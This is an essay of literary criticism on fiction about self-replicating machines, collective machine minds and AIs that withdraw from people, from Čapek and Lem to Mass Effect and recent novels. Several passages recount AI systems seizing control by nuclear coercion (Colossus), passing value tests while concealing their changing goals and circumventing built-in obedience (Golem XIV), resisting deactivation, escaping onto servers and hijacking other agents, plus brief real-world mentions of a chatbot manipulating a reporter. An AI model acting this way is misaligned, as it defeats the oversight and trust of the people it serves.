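Even a claw is complicated to make. It needs motors, bearings, a power source, a heat sensor, a control system, and steel for its blades and treads. Different industries make these parts, using tools and materials from still other industries. A claw factory would normally depend on all of them, but in Dick's story the war has destroyed most of them. Dneprov's crabs have an easier task because Cookling brings refined metal to their island.

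A small shortfall in parts can be enough to stop machines from multiplying. Suppose a 1,000-tonne factory can make 99 per cent of its own parts by weight, and the other 1 per cent, perhaps computer chips, has to come from outside. Each copy of the factory then needs 10 tonnes of chips. If every factory builds one copy in each round, there are 1,024 factories after ten rounds, and the 1,023 new ones have used 10,230 tonnes of chips. A stockpile of 100 tonnes is enough for only ten copies. The first three rounds produce seven, and the chips run out partway through the fourth.

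Chips wear out, which makes this worse, because the machines need replacements even if they stop multiplying. They could use a cruder design that they can make entirely by themselves, but it would probably not perform as well.

The stories also tend to leave out the human work that keeps an automated system running, such as noticing a strange noise, working out its cause and improvising a repair when the right part isn't available. Dick's automatic factories seem badly equipped for this work. A nonsense word in a complaint confuses them, so an unlisted fault should too, yet they manage to devise and launch their seeds. Dick may have assumed that survival needs less understanding than conversation does, as it does for plants. But the factories have had only five years to develop seeds, far less time than plants had.

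Čapek did account for some of the workers. During the siege the managers watch a table lamp, because as long as it burns they know their own people are still running the electrical works. The light goes out when the works fall. The robots evidently restore the power, since their spindles are turning a year later.

The scientist J. D. Bernal tried to take supplies seriously in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), which proposed self-sustaining colonies in space. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes his plan for a hollow globe about ten miles across, built largely from an asteroid. It would have an outer skin able to regenerate after meteorite damage, equipment for catching meteoric matter, a supply of solar energy and stores of solid oxygen, ice and hydrocarbons. It would recycle all its waste, because there would be nowhere else to get more material. Eventually it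 would build another globe alongside itself. Bernal's globes would be independent of the Earth but not of people, since each would have twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants.

Čapek and Dick do have a reply to this, which is that their machines inherit an industry instead of having to create one. The robots of *R.U.R.* work in the mines, mills and farms for years before the revolt, and afterwards they only have to continue. Čapek also explains why people let this go so far. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. Gall says that anyone who proposed stopping production would be stoned to death, and Busman insists that demand controls output, whatever the managers want. Winston Churchill referred to the play in his 1931 essay "Fifty Years Hence", in which he wrote that mankind had "gone too far to go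 back".

War gives people a reason to hand over control. A munitions factory is more useful if it can survive bombing, find its own materials and keep working when its staff are dead or cut off. Those abilities are also most of what a factory needs to run without people, and the engineers in "Autofac" had good reasons to provide them. In "Second Variety", people can no longer supervise the factories at all, because the factories' products kill anyone who comes close.

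This reply is convincing for most of industry, because machines that already do a job for people could keep doing it without them. It is weaker for the work that people still do. Employers automate common tasks first, since those repay the expense, and tend to leave people with the rare, awkward or secret ones. An automated economy could therefore run for years with very few human workers and still depend on them for a part or a process that it cannot replace. The robots of *R.U.R.* overlook such a dependence when they spare the builder and kill Gall, who might have recovered the formula after some years of experiments.

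## How many machines become one mind, and why it seems alien

An industry that runs without people consists of many machines, and something has to coordinate them. The robots of *R.U.R.* follow a manifesto, and Dick's automatic factories keep to plans that their engineers drew up during a war. In other stories the coordination becomes a kind of mind. Writers have imagined such a collective in four main ways: as a swarm, a network, a merger of two systems, or a society. The form determines whether the people in the story have anyone to negotiate with and whether destroying part of the collective would help them.

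### A cloud of flies

In Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), a heavily armed spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*. Something has wiped the memories of the *Condor*'s crew. The second crew comes to suspect that an alien ship landed there a very long time ago and left behind machines that could copy themselves. The machines fought one another, and two forms survived: metal bushes that stay in one place, and tiny flying machines that resemble insects.

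One fly can do very little, and a handful are harmless. When threatened, they gather into huge clouds that travel fast and can climb to the top of the troposphere, the layer of air that contains the weather. A cloud disables intelligent enemies with a surge of electromagnetic interference, as happened to the crew of the *Condor*. Neither the flies nor the cloud know that they are in a battle. Each fly responds to its neighbours and surroundings, and together these responses produce a manoeuvre that looks clever, much as a flock of starlings can turn without a leader.

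Lem's flies could develop these responses through selection, without a designer, because those whose habits combined into a good defence left more copies. Lem defended this kind of unplanned competence in *Summa Technologiae*, his book of speculation about technology, also published in 1964. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes a passage on the genetic code, which Lem says "does not understand anything" and yet achieves more than human wisdom does.

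Nobody can bargain with the flies, because there is nobody to receive an offer or accept a surrender. The crew try more and more force and conclude that only disrupting the whole planet would destroy the swarm. But the swarm only reacts and cannot plan an attack, so people can live with it by leaving it alone. Rohan, the ship's navigator, walks into the canyons to look for four missing men. He wears a device that hides his brain activity, stays calm and threatens nothing, and he comes back unharmed. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski argues that the human advantage in the novel is the "ability to stop".

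This solution works because the humans have somewhere else to go. If the flies lived in Warsaw, stopping would be much less attractive.

### The geth

The geth are machines in *Mass Effect*, a series of role-playing games that the Canadian studio BioWare began in 2007. The quarians, an alien people, built them for labour and war. According to Anders and Krell, each geth had just enough intelligence for its assigned tasks. A single geth program can move a body and interpret what its sensors pick up, but not much more. When programs connect, they pool their spare processing power and can reason, plan and argue.

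The quarians built safeguards into the geth to keep them from becoming sentient. But as they came to rely on the geth, they networked them to do harder and harder jobs. The network became intelligent while each program remained as limited as its designers intended, so testing the programs one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong.

A network of programs could improve faster than it grows, because the number of possible links rises faster than the number of programs. A group of n programs contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten programs make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Ten times as many programs gives roughly a hundred times as many pairs. But a committee of a thousand people has as many pairs as a thousand programs, so the number of pairs alone doesn't prove that a larger network thinks better.

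The games are vague about how quickly geth intelligence grows with numbers. Trick Weekes, one of the writers, has described the growth as exponential. But Legion, a geth unit built to deal with other species, houses 1,183 programs and is eleven times as powerful as a standard unit. If a standard unit holds about 108 programs, power has risen only in proportion to the number of programs.

The geth don't depend on particular bodies. A program that runs a soldier can run a starship an hour later, so shooting soldiers achieves little. Cutting the connections between programs should do more damage, but a network of a thousand that splits evenly becomes two working networks of five hundred, which together keep half the original connections between pairs. In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), the quarians attack a vast structure that the geth are building to house every program, and destroy it with many programs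 already inside. The survivors become less intelligent. To avoid extinction, they accept control by the Reapers, ancient machine starships that periodically wipe out advanced civilisations. A partial attack on a collective like this may leave an enemy that is less able to judge whether an agreement will harm it.

Negotiation is possible, since the geth reach decisions by consensus and send Legion as a kind of ambassador. But the consensus can break, and by the time the player meets Legion, a minority whom the other geth call heretics have already joined the Reapers. An agreement with the geth would therefore need to cover what happens if some of them leave. In one ending of the quarian conflict, the player persuades both sides to stop fighting, and the geth then reprogram the quarians' protective suits to strengthen their immune systems.

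The next *Mass Effect* game might have tested that peace. According to leaked plot details, the geth were one of three powers in a galactic cold war. BioWare announced its closure on 21 October 2026, and the game was canceled (Ortutay, 2026, *Video game developer BioWare shuts down, next 'Mass Effect' canceled*).

### Two computers and one language

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), just two machines become one mind. In the 1990s, the United States of North America gives a computer in the Rocky Mountains control of its nuclear weapons. The President makes the transfer irreversible because he expects an unemotional machine that nobody can tamper with to be safer than people. Colossus then announces that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. Guardian's makers receive the same request. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, agrees because the request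 seems to fit the computer's defence mission.

The two computers start with mathematics, a sensible choice because their builders share neither a language nor a political system. They develop a common language from it and are soon exchanging scientific theories beyond anything people know. The scientists on both sides can record every message, but the exchange is too fast for them to follow what the machines are discussing.

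The two governments cut the link to protect their military secrets, and the computers demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The leaders give in and the computers destroy the missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

Before the link, each computer was the only thing in the world that could have resisted the other. Two governments that distrusted each other had, without planning to, set up their machines to check each other. The merger ends this, and separating the machines, the obvious remedy, becomes an attack on the merged mind. Anyone who hopes rival machines will restrain each other has to explain why they wouldn't find more in common with each other than with their owners.

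Colossus explains its plans for humanity and listens to Forbin's objections, but then carries on as planned. The scientists try to disable the warheads gradually during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates one of them in its silo and has a missile fired at Los Angeles as punishment. In the sequels, its rule ends when Martians immobilise it so that they can take half the Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of the human population.

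### The TechnoCore

In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and its three sequels, breakaway AIs form a civilisation called the TechnoCore. It hides partly in the farcasters, portals that let people step from one planet to another. A representative of the Core also sits on a council of the human government, the Hegemony, and appears to be helping.

The AIs have political factions. The Stables want to go on living alongside humanity, the Volatiles want to get rid of it, and the Ultimates care only about building the Ultimate Intelligence, a machine god. The AIs form these factions even though they can exchange thoughts directly, because they disagree about what to want, and sharing information settles only disagreements about facts.

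Of the four collectives, the Core gives human diplomats the most options. They could look for allies among the factions and try to keep the hostile ones in a minority. But no faction can make promises for the others, and a friendly majority may not last. People also have to trust the Core's representative, because they have no independent way to find out what the factions have decided.

Meina Gladstone, who leads the Hegemony, tries to destroy the Core by ordering the destruction of every farcaster, since people believe that the Core lives inside the farcaster system. Civilisation collapses on many planets because their people depended on the farcasters. Yet in *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), set more than 275 years later, representatives of the Core are secretly collaborating with the Church that now rules.

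### Insects, slaves and breakaway colonies

Writers usually base a collective mind on something readers already know, such as insects, which coordinate without anyone in charge. BioWare's artists gave geth spacecraft moving legs based on a fly rubbing its legs together, although geth society works more like a parliament than a hive. The comparison with insects also leads readers to expect people to destroy the machines with little hesitation, as most people would a wasps' nest. Rohan eventually wants to petition for the machines of Regis III to be left in peace, which is harder for him and more interesting because Lem gives him nothing to sympathise with.

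Slavery gives the machines a grievance. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on automation links robots to its entry on slavery. "Geth" means "servant of the people" in the quarian language, and the war begins after geth start asking whether they have souls. The quarians treat the question as a fault and order every geth deactivated. Such a story starts with an injustice and ends with a possible remedy, freedom, while a story about a swarm has neither.

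A breakaway colony already has its freedom and wants others to respect it. Simmons uses a political term, "secede", for what the AIs do. The geth move from the position of slaves to that of a breakaway colony when the war ends. They hold the quarian home world and, as Anders and Krell note, destroy anyone who enters their territory, but they don't pursue the survivors, so there is at least a border that negotiators can understand.

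In Hiroshi Yamamoto's Japanese novel *The Stories of Ibis*, androids have built their own civilisation and people have become the minority. The humans live in scattered colonies and resent the androids, who are more cultured and more successful. An android named Ibis tells a travelling human storyteller seven tales of people and machines.

Colossus doesn't fit any of these models very well. It behaves like a dictator, for example when it says that Forbin and the rest of humanity will come to respect and even love it.

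### The ocean and the shoggoth

Lem went furthest from any familiar model in *Solaris* (1961), where the alien is an ocean rather than a machine. It covers most of a distant planet, and generations of scientists have failed to establish what it is doing or whether it means anything by it. The ocean makes living copies of people from the researchers' memories and sends them to the station above it. One researcher, Kris Kelvin, wakes to find a copy of his dead wife in the room. Lem never says whether these visitors are gifts, probes or a by-product of something else.

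The people in the novel never get a clear answer from the ocean. Konior (2023) suggests that the ocean could serve as an archetype of inhuman intelligence, "indifferent, foreign, and creative in its distorted reflection of humanity". She also notes that several AI companies have named products after the novel.

Unlike the other collectives, the ocean has no makers, so its strangeness doesn't result from anyone's mistake. Thirty years earlier, H. P. Lovecraft had imagined strange servants in *At the Mountains of Madness*, a short novel written in 1931. Explorers in Antarctica find the city of the Elder Things, aliens who settled the Earth long before people existed. To build their cities, the Elder Things bred shoggoths, masses of black slime typically about 15 feet across that could form eyes and limbs as needed. Shoggoths obeyed hypnotic commands without being properly conscious.

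Over millions of years some shoggoths mutated, developed minds of their own and rebelled. The Elder Things won, but they couldn't exterminate the shoggoths because they needed the labour and had forgotten how to create life. When the explorers arrive, shoggoths still live in the abandoned city, where they make poor copies of their masters' art and repeat a cry their masters once used.

This is much the same trap that Butler and Forster described, but with slime instead of machines. The story also shows how easily a slave can be made to look like a monster. Lovecraft's narrator comes to admire the Elder Things as fellow scientists and declares that "they were men", though they look like winged barrels. He never says the same of the enslaved creatures that built the city. Lovecraft was an outspoken racist, which helps explain why a slave revolt frightened him more than slavery did.

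The shoggoth became a joke about language models in the early 2020s, when a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew one wearing a tiny smiley-face mask. AI researchers and engineers took up the image in 2023. The shoggoth represents the model after the first main stage of making a chatbot, in which a company trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. The model can then continue almost any kind of document in almost any voice. The mask represents the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the company uses people's judgements of the model's answers to make it behave like a polite assistant.

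People in AI began to speak of "glimpsing the shoggoth" when a chatbot became unhinged. The standard example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade a reporter to leave his wife in early 2023.

Lovecraft's creature suits the joke better than most monsters would, because it mimics voices it may not understand. The mask is misleading, though, since a mask leaves the face under it unchanged, whereas the second stage of training alters the model itself. The image also encourages people to imagine a single creature with its own plans behind the polite answers, and nothing in the training method guarantees that one exists.

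Brown recounts Lem's thought experiment in *Summa Technologiae* about a giant gramophone that holds a hundred trillion recorded answers and understands nothing. It copes badly with follow-up questions, so its designer keeps improving it until it can link facts and draw conclusions. By the end it is an ordinary thinking machine, but Lem finds no particular improvement at which it started to think. On this view, someone who saw how a talking machine worked might still not be able to say whether it had a mind.

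### Whose motives are these?

Critics disagree about what such fiction describes, and some hold that it projects human conquest and slavery onto machines. The A.V. Club's *It's Time to Reckon with Mass Effect's Police State Heart* objects to how the game makes peace between the quarians and the geth, whom the quarians created to be slaves. Everyone is supposed to get along on terms chosen by Commander Shepard, the player's character, who belongs to neither side. The article calls this "colonized mediation". Callahan, in *Don't Fear the Reapers, Fear Multiculturalism*, accepts that the games can legitimately be read as supporting respect between cultures, but observes that they repeatedly make players decide the fate of whole species.

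In *Mass Effect 2* (2010), Shepard must either destroy the heretic geth or rewrite their code so that they rejoin the majority. Critics have compared this with settlers' treatment of Indigenous peoples. For more than a century, the Canadian state and churches sent Indigenous children to residential schools that tried to replace their languages and beliefs. They considered this merciful, just as rewriting the geth looks more merciful than destroying them.

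Vanessa Erat, a scholar who has also written about the games' treatment of non-human minorities, draws a more favourable conclusion. She thinks the conflict between quarians and geth shows how well games can create empathy for the vulnerable. Both responses assume that the geth stand for people.

Lem is the best advocate for the opposing view, that good fiction about machine minds should warn readers against expecting human motives. In *Summa Technologiae* he predicted that thinking machines would not revolt, because all myths of such a revolt share a "common anthropomorphic denominator". Human motives come from one evolutionary history, and a mind with a different history needn't have them. His fictional supercomputer Golem XIV, for example, has no interest in power. Lem didn't find this reassuring, since he also expected dangers "that we cannot even imagine today".

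One way to test the two views is to remove resentment, pride and the love of freedom from each story and see how much of the plot is left. *R.U.R.* loses its main plot, because Radius has no reason to lead a revolt. The TechnoCore loses most of its politics. *The Invincible* doesn't change at all, and most of *Colossus* remains, because a machine with missiles and orders to prevent war could reach much the same result without caring whether anyone loved it.

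Without the slavery allegory, only part of the geth's story would survive. The geth would no longer ask whether they have souls, and players would lose the part they remember best. The war could still happen, because a system with work to finish has a reason to resist being switched off whether or not it values its freedom. So the slavery reading explains a good deal about how BioWare told the story and why it moves people, but it doesn't show that the underlying danger is imaginary.

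*Mass Effect* was an attempt to do what Lem recommended. Weekes has said that the team wanted to avoid an AI that was "all but a human brain that happens to be in a robot", and consensus was their solution. Yet when Legion gives up its existence to pass on an upgrade that will make the geth true individuals, it says "I" instead of "we" for the first time. The game presents this as a triumph, even though it makes a mind designed to be unlike a human one more human.

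Lem wasn't consistent either. His *Fables for Robots* and *The Cyberiad* are set in a mock-medieval universe of robot kings, knights and peasants, where even the dogs and their fleas are robots. These robots have the full range of human motives. But the stories are fairy tales, and readers are unlikely to take them as forecasts.

*The Invincible* also does not belong entirely to Lem's side of the argument, because it is a story critical of conquest. A warship's crew arrives on a planet, loses some men and attacks the local inhabitants with increasing violence, until one officer decides that the inhabitants have a right to be there. The crew's mistake is to treat the flies as an enemy with intentions, so the novel's warning against attributing human motives to them is also a criticism of human conquest.

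Writers outside the English-speaking world also used the slavery plot. Čapek's word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour. *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), a Swedish satire published under the name Olof Johannesson, instead retells Butler's joke from the viewpoint of the victorious machines. Its narrator is a future machine that describes history as if people had existed in order to build computers.

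Konior gives another reason to be careful about sorting the books by country. She objects to treating "non-western" ideas about AI as inherently more ethical or harmonious than Western ones, and remarks that nobody does this for Poland because it isn't foreign enough to be useful. Lem set human-centred ethics aside in *Summa Technologiae* and looked at technology with detachment, so he doesn't offer a gentler tradition.

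Lem expected machine intelligence to evolve by its own route, and he was right that learning would beat hand-written rules. But he could hardly have foreseen that language models would learn from human writing, which is full of slaves, rebels and conquerors. This weakens the case for alien motives, because a model trained on that writing may imitate these characters' motives without having shared their history. Projecting human motives onto machines could then be partly self-fulfilling, because people would have given the machine the character they feared.

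### Agents in recent novels

Novelists have begun to write about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Craig Stanfill's thriller *Carbon Zero*, which Kirkus Reviews reviewed in 2026, is set in 2036. Abigail Thompson, a doctoral student at MIT, is a summer intern at a company called Intelligenics. Hoping to impress her superiors, she demonstrates Xerxes, an agent she has built to administer networks, and sets it to work on averting climate change, with disastrous consequences.

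Stanfill has a doctorate in computer science and, according to his publicity, forty years' experience of building AI. In a column for Townhall, the conservative broadcaster Hugh Hewitt says Xerxes escapes onto the world's servers and captures other AI agents to help with its mission. Hewitt compares this to the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. His column is enthusiastic and ends with a discount offer on the book, so it is more reliable about what happens in the plot than about whether it could happen.

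Stanfill's collective differs from the older ones because its members are captured. Colossus and Guardian both ask to be linked, and geth programs are built to share, but the agents that Xerxes takes over have no choice. The nearest real equivalent is a botnet, a large number of hijacked computers controlled by one operator, often without their owners noticing. The name Xerxes fits, because the Persian king invaded Greece with soldiers conscripted from the peoples he ruled. Stanfill's collective has a weakness that Lem's swarm lacks, since defenders can concentrate on the one agent giving the orders.

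The rest of society has lost control of Xerxes, but Hewitt reports that its human creator still controls it. Most separation stories skip the possibility that one person keeps control. A government facing such an agent would have to negotiate with its creator and might not even need to talk to the agent.

Other recent writers have gone back to older models. In Bernard Doucette's *Higher Intelligence* (2025), a company buys a powerful program named Archi and adds intuition, creativity and emotion before releasing it, which at least explains the machine's human motives. Kirkus Reviews calls the result malevolent. In a novel by Hilf, an all-controlling AI called GAIA goes rogue, and human civilisation collapses in 2064. Kirkus Reviews quotes a passage in which GAIA's "mycological architecture" rebuilds itself from moment to moment. A fungus is a good model for a network because it can spread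 for miles underground and has no central organ to destroy.

The collective in *The Merrill Protocol* is the least violent of these collectives. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, AI systems around the world begin to hesitate, question commands and refuse requests that would cause harm. The code that causes this spreads "not by force, but by recognition". Governments suspect a coordinated breach and call it a rebellion, though it is closer to a strike.

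## How the machines break off contact, and why

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, two machines go beyond refusing people and stop answering them altogether. The title page of the current Polish edition (Lem, 2019) presents the work as a book that Indiana University Press will publish in 2047, with a foreword and an afterword by two invented scientists. Between these, the computer Golem XIV lectures to human audiences. The first version, published in 1973, contained only the foreword and one lecture (Bereś, *Potwór z Massachusetts*, 2015), so Golem was still talking when it ended. Lem completed the book in 1981 by adding a second lecture and the afterword, which is set after Golem has fallen silent. The whole text is available in English in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*.

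### Obedience as a drive

The foreword's fictional author, Irving Creve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how Pentagon planners in the 1980s conceive a single machine strategist that would weigh economic, military, political and social data together and keep the United States supreme. A federal board with a first-year budget of $19 billion hires IBM and other companies to build it. At first, engineers construct every generation of machine. Shortly after 2000, they start breeding designs as patterns of symbols inside the federal computer network, at night when few people are using it, and build hardware only for the designs that seem worth it.

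Creve compares the older computers to insects, because they could not question or alter their programs. The new ones have to learn, as children do, and learning makes them more independent, which makes loyalty a problem. The builders want the strategist to serve the national interest and the principles of the Constitution, and to submit to the President's decisions. They build this obedience into its structure, much as evolution builds drives into people, because a mind can revise ethics it has been taught. Creve's example is the sexual urge, which nobody can abolish by a simple act of will, even though people can change their whole outlook on life.

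Professor Eldon Patch tells a scientific congress that this won't work. He argues that a computer may cross an "axiological threshold" (axiology is the study of value), after which it can question every principle its makers gave it. If it cannot defy a command directly, it may find a way around it.

Creve's own example shows how that might happen. People still have the sexual urge but invented contraception, so the urge no longer reliably leads to reproduction. A machine with an unalterable drive to obey the President could likewise defeat the drive's purpose, perhaps by influencing which orders he gives.

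The board and the White House dismiss Patch, and someone organises a campaign to discredit him. The public prefers a sociologist's bestseller, which predicts that the strategist will subjugate humanity, either alone or in a secret pact with its Russian counterpart. This is roughly the plot of *Colossus*. In 2019 ETHOR BIS, a computer the government ordered for research on machine morals, passes every test of its values and resists all attempts to subvert it. A year later the first Golem takes up a post at the White House without mass protest.

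The test should have reassured nobody, because it covers one machine with a reputation for "unimpeachable morals" and not the larger ones that follow, and because a machine past Patch's threshold might have its own reasons for passing. Golem XIV hides what is happening to it. In a second introduction, written from the Pentagon's side, an anonymous writer complains that Golem turned from its builders' machine into its own builder without telling anyone. Golem replies to a committee of Congress that Daedalus also failed to tell King Minos about "certain properties of feather and wax", meaning the wings he used to escape from the king's island.

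The failures begin in 2023. Golem XII, serving as chief of the general staff during a crisis, assesses a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him. The Pentagon has it dismantled. The factory rejects Golem XIII as defective. Golem XIV takes nearly two years to set up. When it first sees the annual plans for nuclear attack, it tells the assembled experts that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to take it apart.

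The board's last hope is a more powerful machine of a new design, Honest Annie, whose second name is short for "annihilator". After nine months of the normal education in information and ethics, she cuts herself off from the outside world and stops responding. Officials suspect her builders of sabotage, but a court accepts that nobody has done anything hostile. One expert witness explains that the highest intelligence "cannot be the humblest slave". By then the country has spent $276 billion on machines that Creve calls "luminal philosophers" because they compute with light. The Pentagon lends both surviving machines to MIT.

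Annie's silence fits Patch's warning fairly well, because if she no longer receives orders, she doesn't have to disobey them. Lem doesn't confirm that this is why she went silent.

The witness's remark is memorable but doesn't prove much. A machine can question a value without giving it up, just as parents can ask why they love their children, accept an evolutionary explanation and go on loving them. A machine that questions its values also needs some value to judge the others by, and Golem has kept one, an intense intellectual curiosity. Golem says that with no tasks, heritage or feelings it can only be a philosopher. That doesn't follow either, because a machine with no tasks might just as well do nothing, but Lem needs Golem to be curious so that it will give its lectures.

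### Zones of silence

The instructions for Golem's new visitors warn that it may change the subject, ignore questions or end a session without explanation. Creve estimates that it can in principle articulate thoughts up to 400,000 times faster than a person. At that rate, an hour of listening to someone would feel to Golem like forty-five years. In its early days at MIT, its remarks would suddenly become too hard to follow, which the team called its "escape". It has since learned to hold back, and Creve compares it to a trained elephant taking care not to hurt anyone while playing.

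In the second lecture, Golem says that minds exist on different levels, separated by "zones of silence" that no amount of learning can cross. A chimpanzee that has learned sign language can recognise a man as a keeper, a runner or a juggler, but not as a mathematician or a priest, because it lacks the means to understand what those are. People are in the same position with the minds above them. They can go on learning forever, but only in a human way, so they never reach a higher level.

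A higher mind can contain a lower one's picture of the world, so some contact is possible, but only in the lower mind's terms. Golem can model a visitor well enough to predict what he will think and say some time later, while the visitor cannot do the same with Golem. But Golem cannot fully express its thoughts in human terms, because simplifying them loses what it wanted to report. Golem grows more indifferent to its audience over time because it knows it can't convey the things it cares about most.

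Some of Creve's colleagues think that people, Golem and Annie are on three successive levels, with Annie the highest. Golem has often tried to talk to Annie, with some results, but the two machines have never managed it in ordinary language, and Golem seems disappointed. Wojewoda (2025), in *Projekt Golem XXV*, attributes the failure to a mismatch between their algorithms. If that is right, it weakens the evidence for levels, because two people with no common language also fail to understand each other, and neither is the higher being. Wojewoda adds that the playwright Sławomir Mrożek thought the book was about loneliness, whether the machine's or Lem's own.

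The comparison with chimpanzees may also exaggerate the barrier. People have writing and mathematics, which let them reason about spaces they cannot picture and check a long proof one line at a time. A patient machine might break its thoughts into steps small enough for people to follow. Even then, contact could fail for lack of time, because a thought that took Golem a day at full speed would take a person more than a thousand years to work through.

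### Nine minutes of electricity

The afterword is by Richard Popp, who used to help Creve arrange Golem's lectures. He reports that at 2:10 in the morning, a few hours after the last lecture, power use rose in both machines' buildings. For nine minutes Golem drew 90 per cent of the power it was allowed. Annie drew 40 per cent more than usual, but she normally generated her own power, and according to one calculation the two used the same amount. Then power use stopped completely, and Golem never spoke again. At its top speed, Golem could have done as much thinking in those nine minutes as a person does in nearly seven years.

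The specialists took a month to get permission to examine the hardware. They found a worn contact and weak radioactivity in some of the components. Most of them decided that the machines had done the damage on purpose, so that nobody could repair or revive them.

Newspapers wrote that Golem had committed suicide, witnesses claimed to have seen a bright vapour rising from the roof, and critics decided that Golem had already been going mad during its last lecture. Popp doesn't believe it was suicide. He points out that Golem controlled its own temperature and air supply and could have killed itself by neglecting them, though this shows only that it had an easier method. He thinks it left with Annie because, for physical reasons, neither could develop further on Earth, but he allows that the attempt may have destroyed them both. He admits his evidence is circumstantial.

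The meter readings suggest that the machines probably acted together, since two unconnected faults would hardly strike two machines of very different design in the same few minutes. If the specialists are right that the damage was deliberate, it suggests that the machines didn't want anyone to bring them back. The evidence doesn't show where they went, or whether they left at all. An observer in the glass gallery above Golem's hardware couldn't have told whether its mind had left or died.

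A secret group called the Hussites, short for "Humanity Salvation Squad", had been planning to destroy both machines. For several months they treated Golem's silence as a trick. No observation could have refuted them, because a machine that was pretending well enough would also have kept its hardware dark and its meter reading flat.

Golem had warned its audience about this kind of reasoning. People listen for radio messages from the stars, hear nothing and conclude that the universe is lifeless. Golem replies that silence needn't mean that those able to speak are unwilling, or that those willing to speak are unable. It says that people and Golem itself, compared with higher minds, are like clever bacteria in a philosopher's blood. The bacteria never see him or his thoughts, but the decay of his body will eventually teach them that he was mortal. The MIT specialists have likewise learned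 from the worn contact about the machine's physical decay, but not about its thoughts.

Palm (2023), in *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych*, separates three ideas that people often combine under the name "technological singularity". These are that lesser intelligences can't predict what a higher intelligence will do, that a higher intelligence would threaten humanity's existence, and that it would turn the universe into thinking matter. Palm finds that Golem's forecast of humanity's future fits the first idea best and doesn't address the conditions for the other two. An unpredictable machine could therefore be harmless or deadly, and people couldn't tell which from its silence alone.

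Popp is not a neutral witness, either, because he and Creve had thought of themselves as Golem's chosen companions and felt cheated when it left. In the foreword, Creve quotes him as saying that Golem has no interest in people because it can learn nothing essential from them. Twenty years later, in 2047, Popp believes that Golem used its last lecture to tell humanity that it would come to no harm. He may have understood something he had missed before, or he may have needed to believe that he had mattered.

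### Three other departures

In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, the machine leaves because its care has weakened the human-like people who depend on it. It could have reduced its help gradually or taught them to manage without it. But they worship it and would still have treated it as a god if it had become stricter, so a complete break makes some sense.

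The break is just as dangerous when the machine means well. People who have forgotten how to look after themselves would face the same loss of food and equipment that kills everyone underground in Forster's "The Machine Stops". Living on the surface would help them, but they would still have to learn quickly.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) brought the story of a departing AI to a mass audience as a romance. Theodore Twombly, who writes personal letters for other people, buys an operating system that names itself Samantha, and they fall in love. Later she disappears for a few frightening minutes. When she returns, she explains that she and other operating systems have written an upgrade that lets them think without relying on matter. Theodore asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she says she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

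In the film *Her*, all the operating systems leave together. One of them, Samantha, tells Theodore that being with him is like reading a book she loves, but reading it so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost endless.

The slowness of human conversation doesn't quite explain why the machines leave, though it is a moving explanation. Samantha can hold more than eight thousand conversations at once, so she doesn't have to wait idly for Theodore to finish a sentence. She could leave a small part of herself behind to talk to him and hardly notice. Golem could have done the same, since Creve says that it towered over people even when it answered mechanically. Slowness can make conversation dull for a machine, but it ends contact only if the machine also decides that the conversation isn't worth even a little of its attention, or that leaving a remnant of itself would be a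 kind of deception.

In Brian Aldiss's "Neanderthal Planet", the title story of a 1970 collection, the machines stay on Earth. They run a future Manhattan and keep the 19,940 remaining people on a reserve. They think people are primitive and mostly ignore them unless someone strays. A writer named Anderson escapes, though he knows it is futile, and a robot that calls itself Euler captures him. Before sending him back, Euler's superior wants to question him about his latest story, in which the settlers of a distant planet go back to living like Neanderthals and are happy.

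The machines demand to know what the story means. Anderson first says that he made it up for fun. When they press him, he suggests that a society may be unable to advance while something primitive holds it back. Within a week, all the machines have gone. His wife congratulates him on tricking them, but he thinks he told them the truth. The machines spoke English, gave themselves personal names and built themselves on a human pattern, all inefficient practices they had inherited from people.

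In Aldiss's story, the machines first ignore people and later leave to get rid of what is human in themselves. Distance alone wouldn't achieve this, because they could take human habits, such as speaking English, with them to another star. They could also have given up English without leaving Manhattan.

### Sorting the motives

Four motives account for most of these breaks, although few of the machines have only one. They differ in what might persuade a machine to resume contact:

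| Motive | Clearest example | What might bring the machine back |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Honest Annie | people getting in its way, or having something it needs |
| Self-protection | the geth | a new threat, or a reason to trust people |
| Benevolence | Campbell's machine | an emergency, or proof that people no longer worship it |
| Inability to communicate | Golem XIV | people who could follow what it says |

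Self-protection is the easiest motive to understand. The geth close their borders after their makers try to deactivate them, and the minds in Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" escape from the man who bred them. In David West's *Occasionally Heroic A.I.*, as Anders and Krell describe it, AIs have built a hidden civilisation inside the internet and forbid one another to reveal it, but one breaks that law to save a boy's life. Such machines may care a great deal about what people do, and so keep watching them.

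Machines with a good grievance against humanity don't always leave because of it. Anders and Krell also describe Alastair Reynolds's *House of Suns*, set six million years in the future, in which humanity has accidentally committed genocide against an early machine race, the First Machines. The machines eventually leave for other galaxies, but the reason given is that they are looking for more advanced technology and knowledge.

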